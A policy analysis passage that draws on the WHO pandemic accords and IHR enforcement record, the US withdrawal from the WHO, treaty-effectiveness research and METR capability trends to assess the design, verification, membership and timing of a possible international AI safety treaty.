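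Negotiators even replaced the word "compliance" in the Agreement with "monitoring implementation" (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025, *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*). Compliance means acting as the law requires, whereas monitoring implementation means checking how well a state has built a rule into its own law and policy. The change left legal duties in place, but it did not give the future mechanism an explicit task of identifying breaches.

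States will use reporting more than any other mechanism, but experience with the IHR gives reasons to doubt it. Governments score their own capacities in an annual questionnaire, and Deol and colleagues note that critics routinely question its reliability because a government can manipulate the answers. Foreign experts also assess a country's preparedness in Joint External Evaluations, and governments review one another in a newer pilot scheme. Both are voluntary, so a government that wants to hide weaknesses can decline to take part.

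Neither accord gives international officials a right to inspect. In the IHR, "inspection" means the examination of ships, luggage, cargo and the like by a country's own authorities. The WHO can offer to send experts to an outbreak, but they support the national authorities, who remain in charge of the assessment.

Neither text contains sanctions. The closest equivalent is the Assembly's power under the WHO Constitution to suspend a member's voting rights and services if the member fails to pay its dues "or in other exceptional circumstances". The Assembly suspended South Africa's vote in 1964 over apartheid, but it has not used the power against a state for breaking the IHR.

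Dispute settlement has also had little practical effect. Under the IHR, a state can declare that it accepts compulsory arbitration, but the declaration applies only to disputes with other states that have also accepted it. No state is known to have taken another to arbitration under the IHR during COVID-19 or before it. A government that fails to report an outbreak harms many countries, and each may prefer that another bring the case. A government might also hesitate to set a precedent that other states could later use against it.

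The strictest enforcement in the pandemic accords may eventually apply to companies, because the WHO could presumably take legal action against a company that breaks a PABS contract. The WHO has no similar remedy against a government.

### How states kept the rules during COVID-19

Two official reviews reported to the Assembly in May 2021. One came from an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The other came from an expert committee that the WHO convened under the IHR. Neither body was a court or had the power to impose consequences on a state.

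China's early reporting of COVID-19 was slow. Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual cases of pneumonia in December 2019. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website, before China had notified it. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received an account on 3 January, although the IHR required a reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but no genome was public until a team of scientists released one on 11 January.

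The WHO, as well as China, contributed to the delay. Its Emergency Committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Clark and Sirleaf panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It blamed the procedure as well as the people, because the IHR required the WHO to seek confirmation from the government concerned before acting on reports from other sources, as they still do under the 2024 amendments.

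On 30 January 2020 the WHO advised against restrictions on travel and trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and Australia announced a similar measure on 1 February. By April, most of the world had at least partly closed its borders. These decisions did not necessarily break the IHR, which permit stricter measures if there is evidence for them. The WHO's advice may also have been wrong for some countries, since closed borders helped Australia and New Zealand keep deaths low that year. Many states more clearly broke the IHR by failing to send the WHO their health reasons within 48 hours of significantly restricting travel.

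Travel bans also weakened the incentive to report. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant, and their government quickly told the WHO. Within days, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. Phelan and Gostin list the lack of clearer rules on travel restrictions as one of the gaps in the 2024 amendments, because fear of restrictions can delay reporting.

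States also failed, less visibly, to prepare. The expert committee on the IHR concluded that states' failure to meet some of their obligations, especially on preparedness, had helped to make the pandemic a long global emergency. *Navigating Hurdles*, a review of the obstacles to the pandemic treaty, notes that several countries had not met all the requirements of the IHR even though the obligations were clear. It describes a proposal by Faviero and colleagues to tie a country's compliance to the International Monetary Fund's regular assessments of its economy. A poor score might then have raised the country's borrowing costs, which would have drawn the attention of its finance ministry. Governments did not adopt this proposal or anything like it.

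During COVID-19, a firm duty to report was not enough to produce prompt reporting. It is less clear whether penalties would have helped, because a local official who already fears dismissal for bad news may hide an outbreak more carefully if the news could also bring international sanctions.

### Do treaties work without enforcement?

The most extensive statistical evidence comes from Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who published a review of treaty research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and found 224, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for a meta-analysis, a statistical method that combines the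 findings of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

The studies measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour, so the researchers put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. But a Z-statistic depends partly on how much data a study had, so it is better at showing whether a treaty had some effect than how much the effect mattered in practice.

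Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but researchers found no measurable benefit in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime issues and security. Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

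The researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. By their definition, a treaty has enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific sanction or consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, and treaties seemed to have less effect when more countries took part in the talks. Poirier and Hoffman think this may happen because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

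On these findings, the prospects for the pandemic accords are poor. About 190 governments negotiated them by consensus in a UN agency and chose compliance mechanisms that consist mainly of transparency and oversight. Hoffman himself applies the result to the IHR and the pandemic treaty, and argues that countries that want treaties to matter will push for enforcement.

This is not proof, partly because the study has no separate category for health. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties in the weaker fields have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough, which are very different conclusions. They call for better evidence on when each design feature works.

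Governments also choose which treaties to join, and those that already intend to behave well may be more willing to accept penalties. A treaty with penalties would then look effective even if the penalties changed nothing. Political scientists had debated this problem for years before Hoffman's review. Jana von Stein argued that a treaty on monetary policy mainly screened for states that would have complied anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, and that selection explained little of the difference between their estimates and von Stein's. Their reply supports the view that law can change behaviour, but it concerns one agreement and does not settle whether enforcement caused the pattern Hoffman's team found across many treaties.

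Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement, which also complicates the case for it. The 2015 paper *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* offers a possible explanation. Countries in a trade agreement exchange concessions, so each has something to lose if the other withdraws its own. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, because a government gains little when another government treats its own citizens well. A treaty may therefore need formal penalties most when its members cannot respond to a violation by withholding a benefit.

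There seems to be no formal reply to Hoffman's study. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a later commentary, accepts that the study casts doubt on treaties without enforcement but still considers a treaty on sharing vaccines essential. Both positions can be reasonable, since even a small chance of fairer distribution may justify negotiating. But Hoffman and Poirier would object that negotiations take attention away from other measures.

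### The case for weak rules

Deol and colleagues are more hopeful about rules without penalties. They cite international relations research which found that states often follow such rules when expectations are clear, outsiders can review progress and governments have a channel for resolving disputes. They want governments to agree on a monitoring framework before the Pandemic Agreement enters into force. It would use independent reviewers as well as self-reports, and its models include the climate convention and the International Labour Organization.

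Hoffman's study gives this view some unexpected support. Treaties seemed to have their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller effects after ratification, and none after entry into force. Poirier told Nautilus that negotiations, with the contacts and public attention they bring, may matter more than the law that follows. If that is true of health, the pandemic talks may already have changed some national policies, and the Agreement would have less effect once it binds states.

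The WHO's tobacco convention shows that a treaty without penalties can still help a willing government defend its laws against a powerful company. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that negotiation and ratification gave the convention's norms a legitimacy that helped governments put them into practice. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay relied on the convention in its defence, and it won in 2016. An AI treaty could help in the same way if a developer challenged a national safety law as arbitrary. The paper also notes that treaty talks can fail or produce an unworkable text, and that the costs come long before any benefits.

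Weak rules can also direct money. The financial mechanism in the amended IHR is meant to do this, but it depends on voluntary contributions. A government that expects help rather than blame has a reason to admit that its laboratories are inadequate, which is the best argument for a non-punitive committee. The NUS Centre for International Law thinks the amendments could gradually raise core capacities if states decide that compliance is in their interest and commit the necessary staff and money.

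These arguments apply best to governments that want to comply but lack funds, expertise or support at home, and much less to a government that has decided to break the rules.

### Why AI drafts include inspections

Several AI treaty drafts assume that some governments will want to break the rules. Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed checks. States would have to keep AI chips in declared data centres, except for groups with less computing power than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors would monitor the data centres and chip factories, and could visit sites where they suspected secret work. Members could also take protective measures against a state that continued to build a forbidden system.

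The IHR have no equivalent because states have different reasons for breaking them. A government that hides an outbreak to protect trade and tourism can rarely keep it secret for long. Infected travellers arrive elsewhere, and under the IHR, the countries that detect them should tell the WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. The usual breach is therefore late reporting, and the most promising remedy is to reduce the losses a government faces when it reports an outbreak, for example by discouraging needless travel bans or paying for the response.

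A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI system would be seeking an advantage over its rivals, and that advantage could grow for as long as the secret lasted. Sick travellers would not expose the secret, as they can with a hidden outbreak. Even a government with no wish to cheat might do so if it feared that a rival already had. Inspections let an honest state show that it has kept its promise. The 2015 paper on antimicrobial resistance gives a similar reason for inspections in disarmament, where every country has an interest in whether the others comply.

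Retaliation also works differently for AI than for public health. Hiding an outbreak is not a useful response to another country's hidden outbreak, but a government could respond to a rival's secret AI project by resuming its own training. The threat of doing so might deter the rival, though carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Early detection is therefore more valuable for AI than for trade, where a country can raise tariffs in response to a breach and lower them later.

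Inspectors could look for the largest AI data centres, which use as much electricity as a city and can be photographed by satellite. But counting the chips would not show what they are computing, so inspectors would also need usage records or monitoring devices in the hardware. With better algorithms, a state could train a dangerous system on fewer chips, and research on those algorithms requires much less equipment for inspectors to find. Verification would therefore be most reliable for very large training runs and least reliable for research on algorithms.

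Detection would not guarantee a penalty either. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state that breaks its nuclear commitments to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The same arrangement for AI could work against a smaller state but hardly against those two. Their main sanction against each other would be the threat to leave the treaty or resume training, so the finding by Hoffman's team about penalties from a court or committee may not apply.

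The health rules' non-punitive approach makes more sense for AI accidents that the developer also wants contained. Penalties for the accident itself would discourage reporting. A treaty could instead exempt promptly reported accidents from penalties and punish only deliberate concealment, which whistleblowers or foreign customers might expose.

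## What does the US departure from the WHO imply for an AI treaty?

The United States left the WHO even though the organization could not give it orders, so it looks unlikely to join a universal AI body with real powers. The departure is weaker evidence against US participation in an agreement among a few countries, because in 2026 the same administration agreed with China to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for serious incidents.

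US absence would weaken an AI treaty more than it has weakened the pandemic accords, because many of the leading AI developers are American. US statements about the WHO concern health, so any comparison with AI is an inference.

### How the United States left

President Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in 2020, but President Biden halted the process, as HealthExec's *Trump signs executive order to withdraw U.S. from the World Health Organization* reports. Trump gave notice again on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He also ordered American diplomats to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, so they missed the last rounds of talks. The US government rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR on 18 July 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

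Trump wrote in the White House's *Executive Order 14155* (2025) that the United States was withdrawing because the WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to reform, could not show its independence from its members' political influence, and charged the United States too much. On the day of departure, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. added that the WHO had obstructed the sharing of information that could have saved American lives. The WHO expressed regret, according to *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) by AABB, an association of blood banks.

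The United States and the WHO disagree about whether the US withdrawal is complete. The WHO Constitution has no procedure for leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the current year. Rubio and Kennedy complained in their statement, published by the US health department (HHS), that the WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming compensation.

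An AI treaty could prevent disputes over withdrawal with a clear exit clause, but its drafters would have to choose the notice period carefully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A state leaving an AI treaty could start a training run that the treaty forbids as soon as its notice period ended, if it already had the chips.

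### The effect on the WHO's budget

In recent years the United States paid the WHO about $111 million a year in mandatory dues and roughly $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to an HHS fact sheet. If cost had been the only problem, the government could have stopped the voluntary contributions, which were 84 per cent of the total, and remained a member.

In his order, Trump complains that China pays nearly 90 per cent less than the US despite its much larger population. That is about right for total contributions but misleading for mandatory dues, which are based mainly on national income. China's dues in 2024 and 2025 were about two thirds of the American ones.

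In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion the WHO first proposed. Members also agreed to raise their dues by 20 per cent, and the WHO later cut about a quarter of its jobs. China promised $500 million over five years. At $100 million a year, this is only about 15 per cent of what the United States used to give, but it makes China more important to an organization that Washington already considered too open to Chinese influence.

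An international AI body would be as vulnerable as the WHO if it relied on voluntary contributions from one country. A funding cut could leave it without inspectors even if every state remained a member. Mandatory dues from member states would help, and so would fees from AI companies, although the WHO has had trouble collecting payments from manufacturers under its influenza framework.

### What the sovereignty campaign claimed

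Opponents in several countries argued that the accords would transfer power from elected governments to the WHO. Slovakia's prime minister made this argument about the Agreement, and sovereignty was also an issue in Argentina, Israel and Italy. In the United States, the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, warned that the Agreement could one day "function as a 'turnkey totalitarian state'", according to The Daily Signal's *'A Healthy Reset'*.

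By 2025 the American government was making similar claims. When HHS rejected the amendments, it said they would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations* quotes Kennedy saying in a video that the amendments opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship". The table compares the main claims about the amendments with their text.

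| Claim | What the amended IHR provide | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO can order lockdowns and travel restrictions | The Director-General issues recommendations, which the text defines as non-binding | False |
| Countries must adopt digital health documents | Countries may issue documents on paper or digitally | False |
| The amendments lead to propaganda and censorship | States must build the capacity to address misinformation, but the text does not tell them to remove anyone's speech | Exaggerated, though it refers to a real provision |
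| The WHO gains a larger role in emergencies | The Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency, and the WHO must help countries obtain health products | Partly true, but the WHO cannot enforce either |

Drafters put a disclaimer in Article 22 of the Pandemic Agreement to prevent the claim about lockdowns, but US officials still made the claim in official statements.

The same kind of disclaimer would be less useful in an AI treaty aimed at catastrophic risk. Drafts such as the one by Scher and colleagues would cap training runs and let inspectors into data centres. Opponents could object to powers the treaty actually grants, and supporters would have to defend them.

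### Objections with more substance

Some American objections are stronger. Rubio and Kennedy argued in their HHS statement that the amendments did too little about political influence on the WHO during outbreaks, especially from China. China's late reply to the WHO in January 2020 partly supports them. But the administration wanted a WHO that could stand up to China and have no influence over the United States. A WHO that could overrule China would need more authority over every member. An AI inspectorate would raise the same difficulty, since a right to inspect Chinese data centres would normally extend to American ones.

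Rubio and Kennedy also complained that the public had too little input. Governments settled the final wording of the amendments at the 2024 Assembly itself, although the IHR require the WHO to circulate proposed amendments four months in advance. The WHO responds that it circulated the original proposals in 2022. This is a reasonable legal defence, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because legislators and the public had no time to study the compromise before the Assembly adopted it.

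The intellectual property objection was about the Agreement. The 49 Republican senators who wrote to President Biden in May 2024 argued that the draft treaty would force technology transfers and destroy patent rights. A congressional report on COVID-19, quoted by The Daily Signal, also concluded that the draft "May Affirmatively Harm the United States". Both criticisms came before the final text, under which technology is transferred only "as mutually agreed". The 20 per cent target for pandemic products could still be costly for companies, but only if they choose to take part.

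The senators' letter would have been a serious obstacle under any president. Two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 opponents can block one. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually withdraw from it. The reversals on the WHO in 2021 and 2025 show how quickly a new president can change course.

The US Senate has nevertheless accepted intrusive treaties. In 1988 it approved the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles by 93 votes to 5, although the treaty let Soviet inspectors visit American sites. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private chemical plants to inspectors, by 74 to 26. Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Both treaties gave the United States the right to check on rivals. The pandemic accords offered no similar right,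 which may partly explain why their weaker rules met more resistance.

### What the United States has accepted on AI

In 2025 the administration opposed international AI governance in general. In February the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China and about sixty others signed. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI.

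The US position on talks with China changed in 2026. The two presidents agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. At a summit in Washington in September, they established the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

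On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But at the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both remarks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe any way to verify the new agreement. AsiaOne's report also does not mention a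 session of the formal dialogue, which the governments had scheduled for November.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

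On the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports. Anadolu's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". Opposition to "globalist" rules would leave room for strict national ones, but in either version Trump was rejecting the kind of limits on development that an AI treaty would need.

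At home, the administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord does not apply to Chinese developers, and breaking it violates no treaty or statute. It could still help a later treaty, because governments could exchange audit results more easily if the auditors were already at work.

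So far, the United States has accepted talks, warnings and a promise about military use, but no limit on how powerful its companies' AI systems may become. It has taken a similar approach to health since leaving the WHO. Rubio and Kennedy promised "direct, bilateral, and results-driven partnerships" in place of membership.

### China's position and the Paris Call

China supports both a universal organization and direct talks with the United States. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. He told the wider summit that AI was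 an engine of growth, and announced $20 million for regional cooperation in areas including digital technology.

It is hard to tell from these statements whether China would accept limits on its own developers. A universal organization would give China allies among developing countries, and China could gain that influence without slowing its AI companies. China could therefore support a new body and still oppose inspections or a cap on training. American officials could test how far China would go by proposing a specific limit with mutual checks.

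Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries did, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

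The Paris Call shows that foreign governments can obtain promises from American companies without the American government taking part. Governments could turn those promises into binding contracts, like the ones planned for vaccine manufacturers, but a developer would still have to obey American law if a contract conflicted with it.

### What each treaty loses without the United States

The pandemic accords keep much of their value without the United States because the other members can still protect one another. A laboratory in Kenya can still detect an outbreak, for example, and its government can still warn its neighbours. The Pandemic Agreement can enter into force with any sixty ratifications. However, the WHO has lost money and expertise, and the PABS system would lose many potential suppliers if American manufacturers stayed out.

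If sixty countries without advanced AI developers promised not to train dangerous AI systems, they would hardly change what anyone builds. American companies could continue as before, which would leave China little reason to stop. Such a treaty might still improve incident reporting and the rules for using AI.

Countries outside the United States and China have some influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. In principle, if the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea joined an AI treaty, they could restrict the supply to countries that refused to join. But all four rely on the United States for security, so they would be very unlikely to cut off its supply, though they might help limit China's, as some already do. Taiwan's diplomatic status would also make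 it difficult for Taiwan to join.

A treaty's rule for entry into force can take account of these differences. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. The Kyoto Protocol instead needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and refused to join, but the protocol took effect in 2005 after Russia ratified it.

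If an AI treaty used a similar rule based on computing power, any country with more than 45 per cent of the total could block the treaty alone. The United States probably has more than that. Drafters would therefore have to choose between giving the United States a veto and letting the treaty take effect without it, in which case the treaty would limit few of the largest developers.

### A small group or every country?

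Only a few governments need to agree, because only a few countries host leading AI developers. Scher and colleagues make the most detailed proposal of this kind, a coalition led by the United States and China. The former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison also argued for starting with those two countries, in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Two governments can trade concessions directly, without satisfying 190 delegations.

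Huang, the World Internet Conference and UN Secretary-General António Guterres all favour the universal approach. The UN advisory body on AI also argued for it in its 2024 report, which examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. People in those 118 countries would share the consequences of an AI catastrophe, though their governments had no say in the rules meant to prevent one.

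That is a strong reason to give them a voice, but not to require everyone's agreement before the first limits take effect. There is also a practical argument for wide membership, since more countries may become able to build dangerous systems, and a government that had no part in writing the rules may be less willing to accept them. Other countries could suspect the United States and China of using safety to protect their lead, much as the Soviet Union suspected the United States over the Baruch Plan.

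The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, shows what a small group of states can achieve. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the text and then opened it to every state. Most countries joined, and the three stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China stayed out, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Two countries that ignored an AI treaty for that long could do far more damage than those tests did, so a small group would have to bring in other capable states quickly.

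The incident channel between the United States and China would be a natural place to start. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The IHR's reporting rules specify both for outbreaks. American and Chinese officials could agree on a list of AI incidents that always require a warning, starting from the list that Gomez and colleagues modelled on the IHR. They could do this without a new organization, and other countries could adopt the list later.

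## Could a treaty negotiated at this pace keep up with AI?

A treaty that took as long as the Pandemic Agreement could not keep up with AI if its rules depended on what AI systems could do when the talks began. It could still be useful if its main duties stayed relevant as the technology changed. A duty to report serious incidents probably would. Governments can also negotiate much faster. They agreed on a treaty about nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

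The London think tank Chatham House has examined COVID-19 for lessons about a possible AI crisis. The other comparisons here between past treaties and AI are inferences.

### How far AI could advance in 65 months

The Assembly decided to negotiate in December 2021, and the current target for the PABS annex is May 2027, 65 months later. One way to estimate how much AI might change in that time is the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

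METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

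If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>65/d</sup> in 65 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three values for *d*, depending on which models the trend covers.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 65 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 9.3 | About 600-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 15.1 | About 35,000-fold |
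| Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 22.3 | About 5 million-fold |

These figures are calculated from a trend and are not forecasts, and small changes in *d* alter them greatly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, and rounding 4.3 down to four raises the result from 35,000 to about 78,000. METR's own confidence interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives a range from about 5,000-fold to more than 350,000-fold. The two faster rates come only from recent models, so applying them to the whole period probably overstates the growth in 2022.

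The growth that METR has measured directly is smaller but still large. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a year into the talks, and GPT-4 in March 2023, six weeks after the zero draft of the Pandemic Agreement. METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. That is a 90-fold increase in 32 months, during which governments went from a first full draft to an adopted treaty without its annex.

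AI has since begun to speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the pace keeps rising, the doubling time will shrink during negotiations, and a calculation with a fixed *d* will understate the change.

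In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to that estimate by bringing their own forecasts forward. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The PABS annex is also targeted for 2027.

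### What task length leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than much real work because they have clear instructions and a computer can check most of the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

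This is a serious criticism of the time horizon as a measure of useful work, but it matters less for the timing of a treaty. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant and the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, AI would reach a given level on real work about 22 months after reaching it on METR's tasks, which is only a third of the 65 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

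Judgement has also improved more slowly than coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the full title of METR's account of the evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had already warned in May 2026 that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

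*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in task length. A 600-fold increase therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

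The speed of the trend is better established than its practical meaning, but that is enough to show which kinds of treaty rules would become outdated quickly. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used in a training run, and better methods halve the power needed for a given ability every year. Sixty-five months after talks began, a run at the cap could produce a system that would have needed about 43 times as much computing power at the start. Negotiators would have to lower the cap repeatedly before anyone had signed the treaty.

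A duty can last much longer if it does not depend on a particular technology. Because the 2005 IHR are not limited to a list of diseases, they applied to COVID-19, which was unknown when governments wrote them. An AI treaty could similarly require states to report any loss of control over an AI system, whatever the system's size or design. Governments would need to update any list of examples in the treaty, but not the duty itself.

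### Faster and slower treaties

The time between the start of talks and an agreed text varies greatly. For the nuclear treaty, the table counts from the accident rather than from the start of talks.

| Subject | Start | Text adopted | Time to adoption | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 5 months | In force on 27 October 1986 |
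| IHR revision after SARS | May 2003 | 23 May 2005 | 2 years | In force on 15 June 2007 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | April 2022 | 17 May 2024 | 25 months | Open for signature since 5 September 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No text yet | 13 years so far | Experts have two years to write one |

The Soviet government did not publicly announce the explosion at Chernobyl for two days, and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That summer, government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks. They could build on guidelines for reporting such accidents that the agency had published in 1985. A state could agree to be bound just by signing, and the treaty needed only three states to enter into force.

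The convention requires little. A state must report an accident if the radiation could cross a border and affect safety in another country, but it may choose whether to report an accident involving nuclear weapons. Governments that had failed to agree on modest limits to their arsenals could accept the convention because it did not limit those arsenals.

The revision of the IHR shows that a crisis can restart stalled work. The Assembly first asked for a revision in 1995, but progress was slow until SARS spread in 2003. Governments then finished the text in two years. It took two more years to enter into force, even though no country had to ratify it.

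The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the most relevant case for timing because it deals with the same technology. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organization's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. The negotiations took 25 months, after a preparatory committee had spent two years on the subject.

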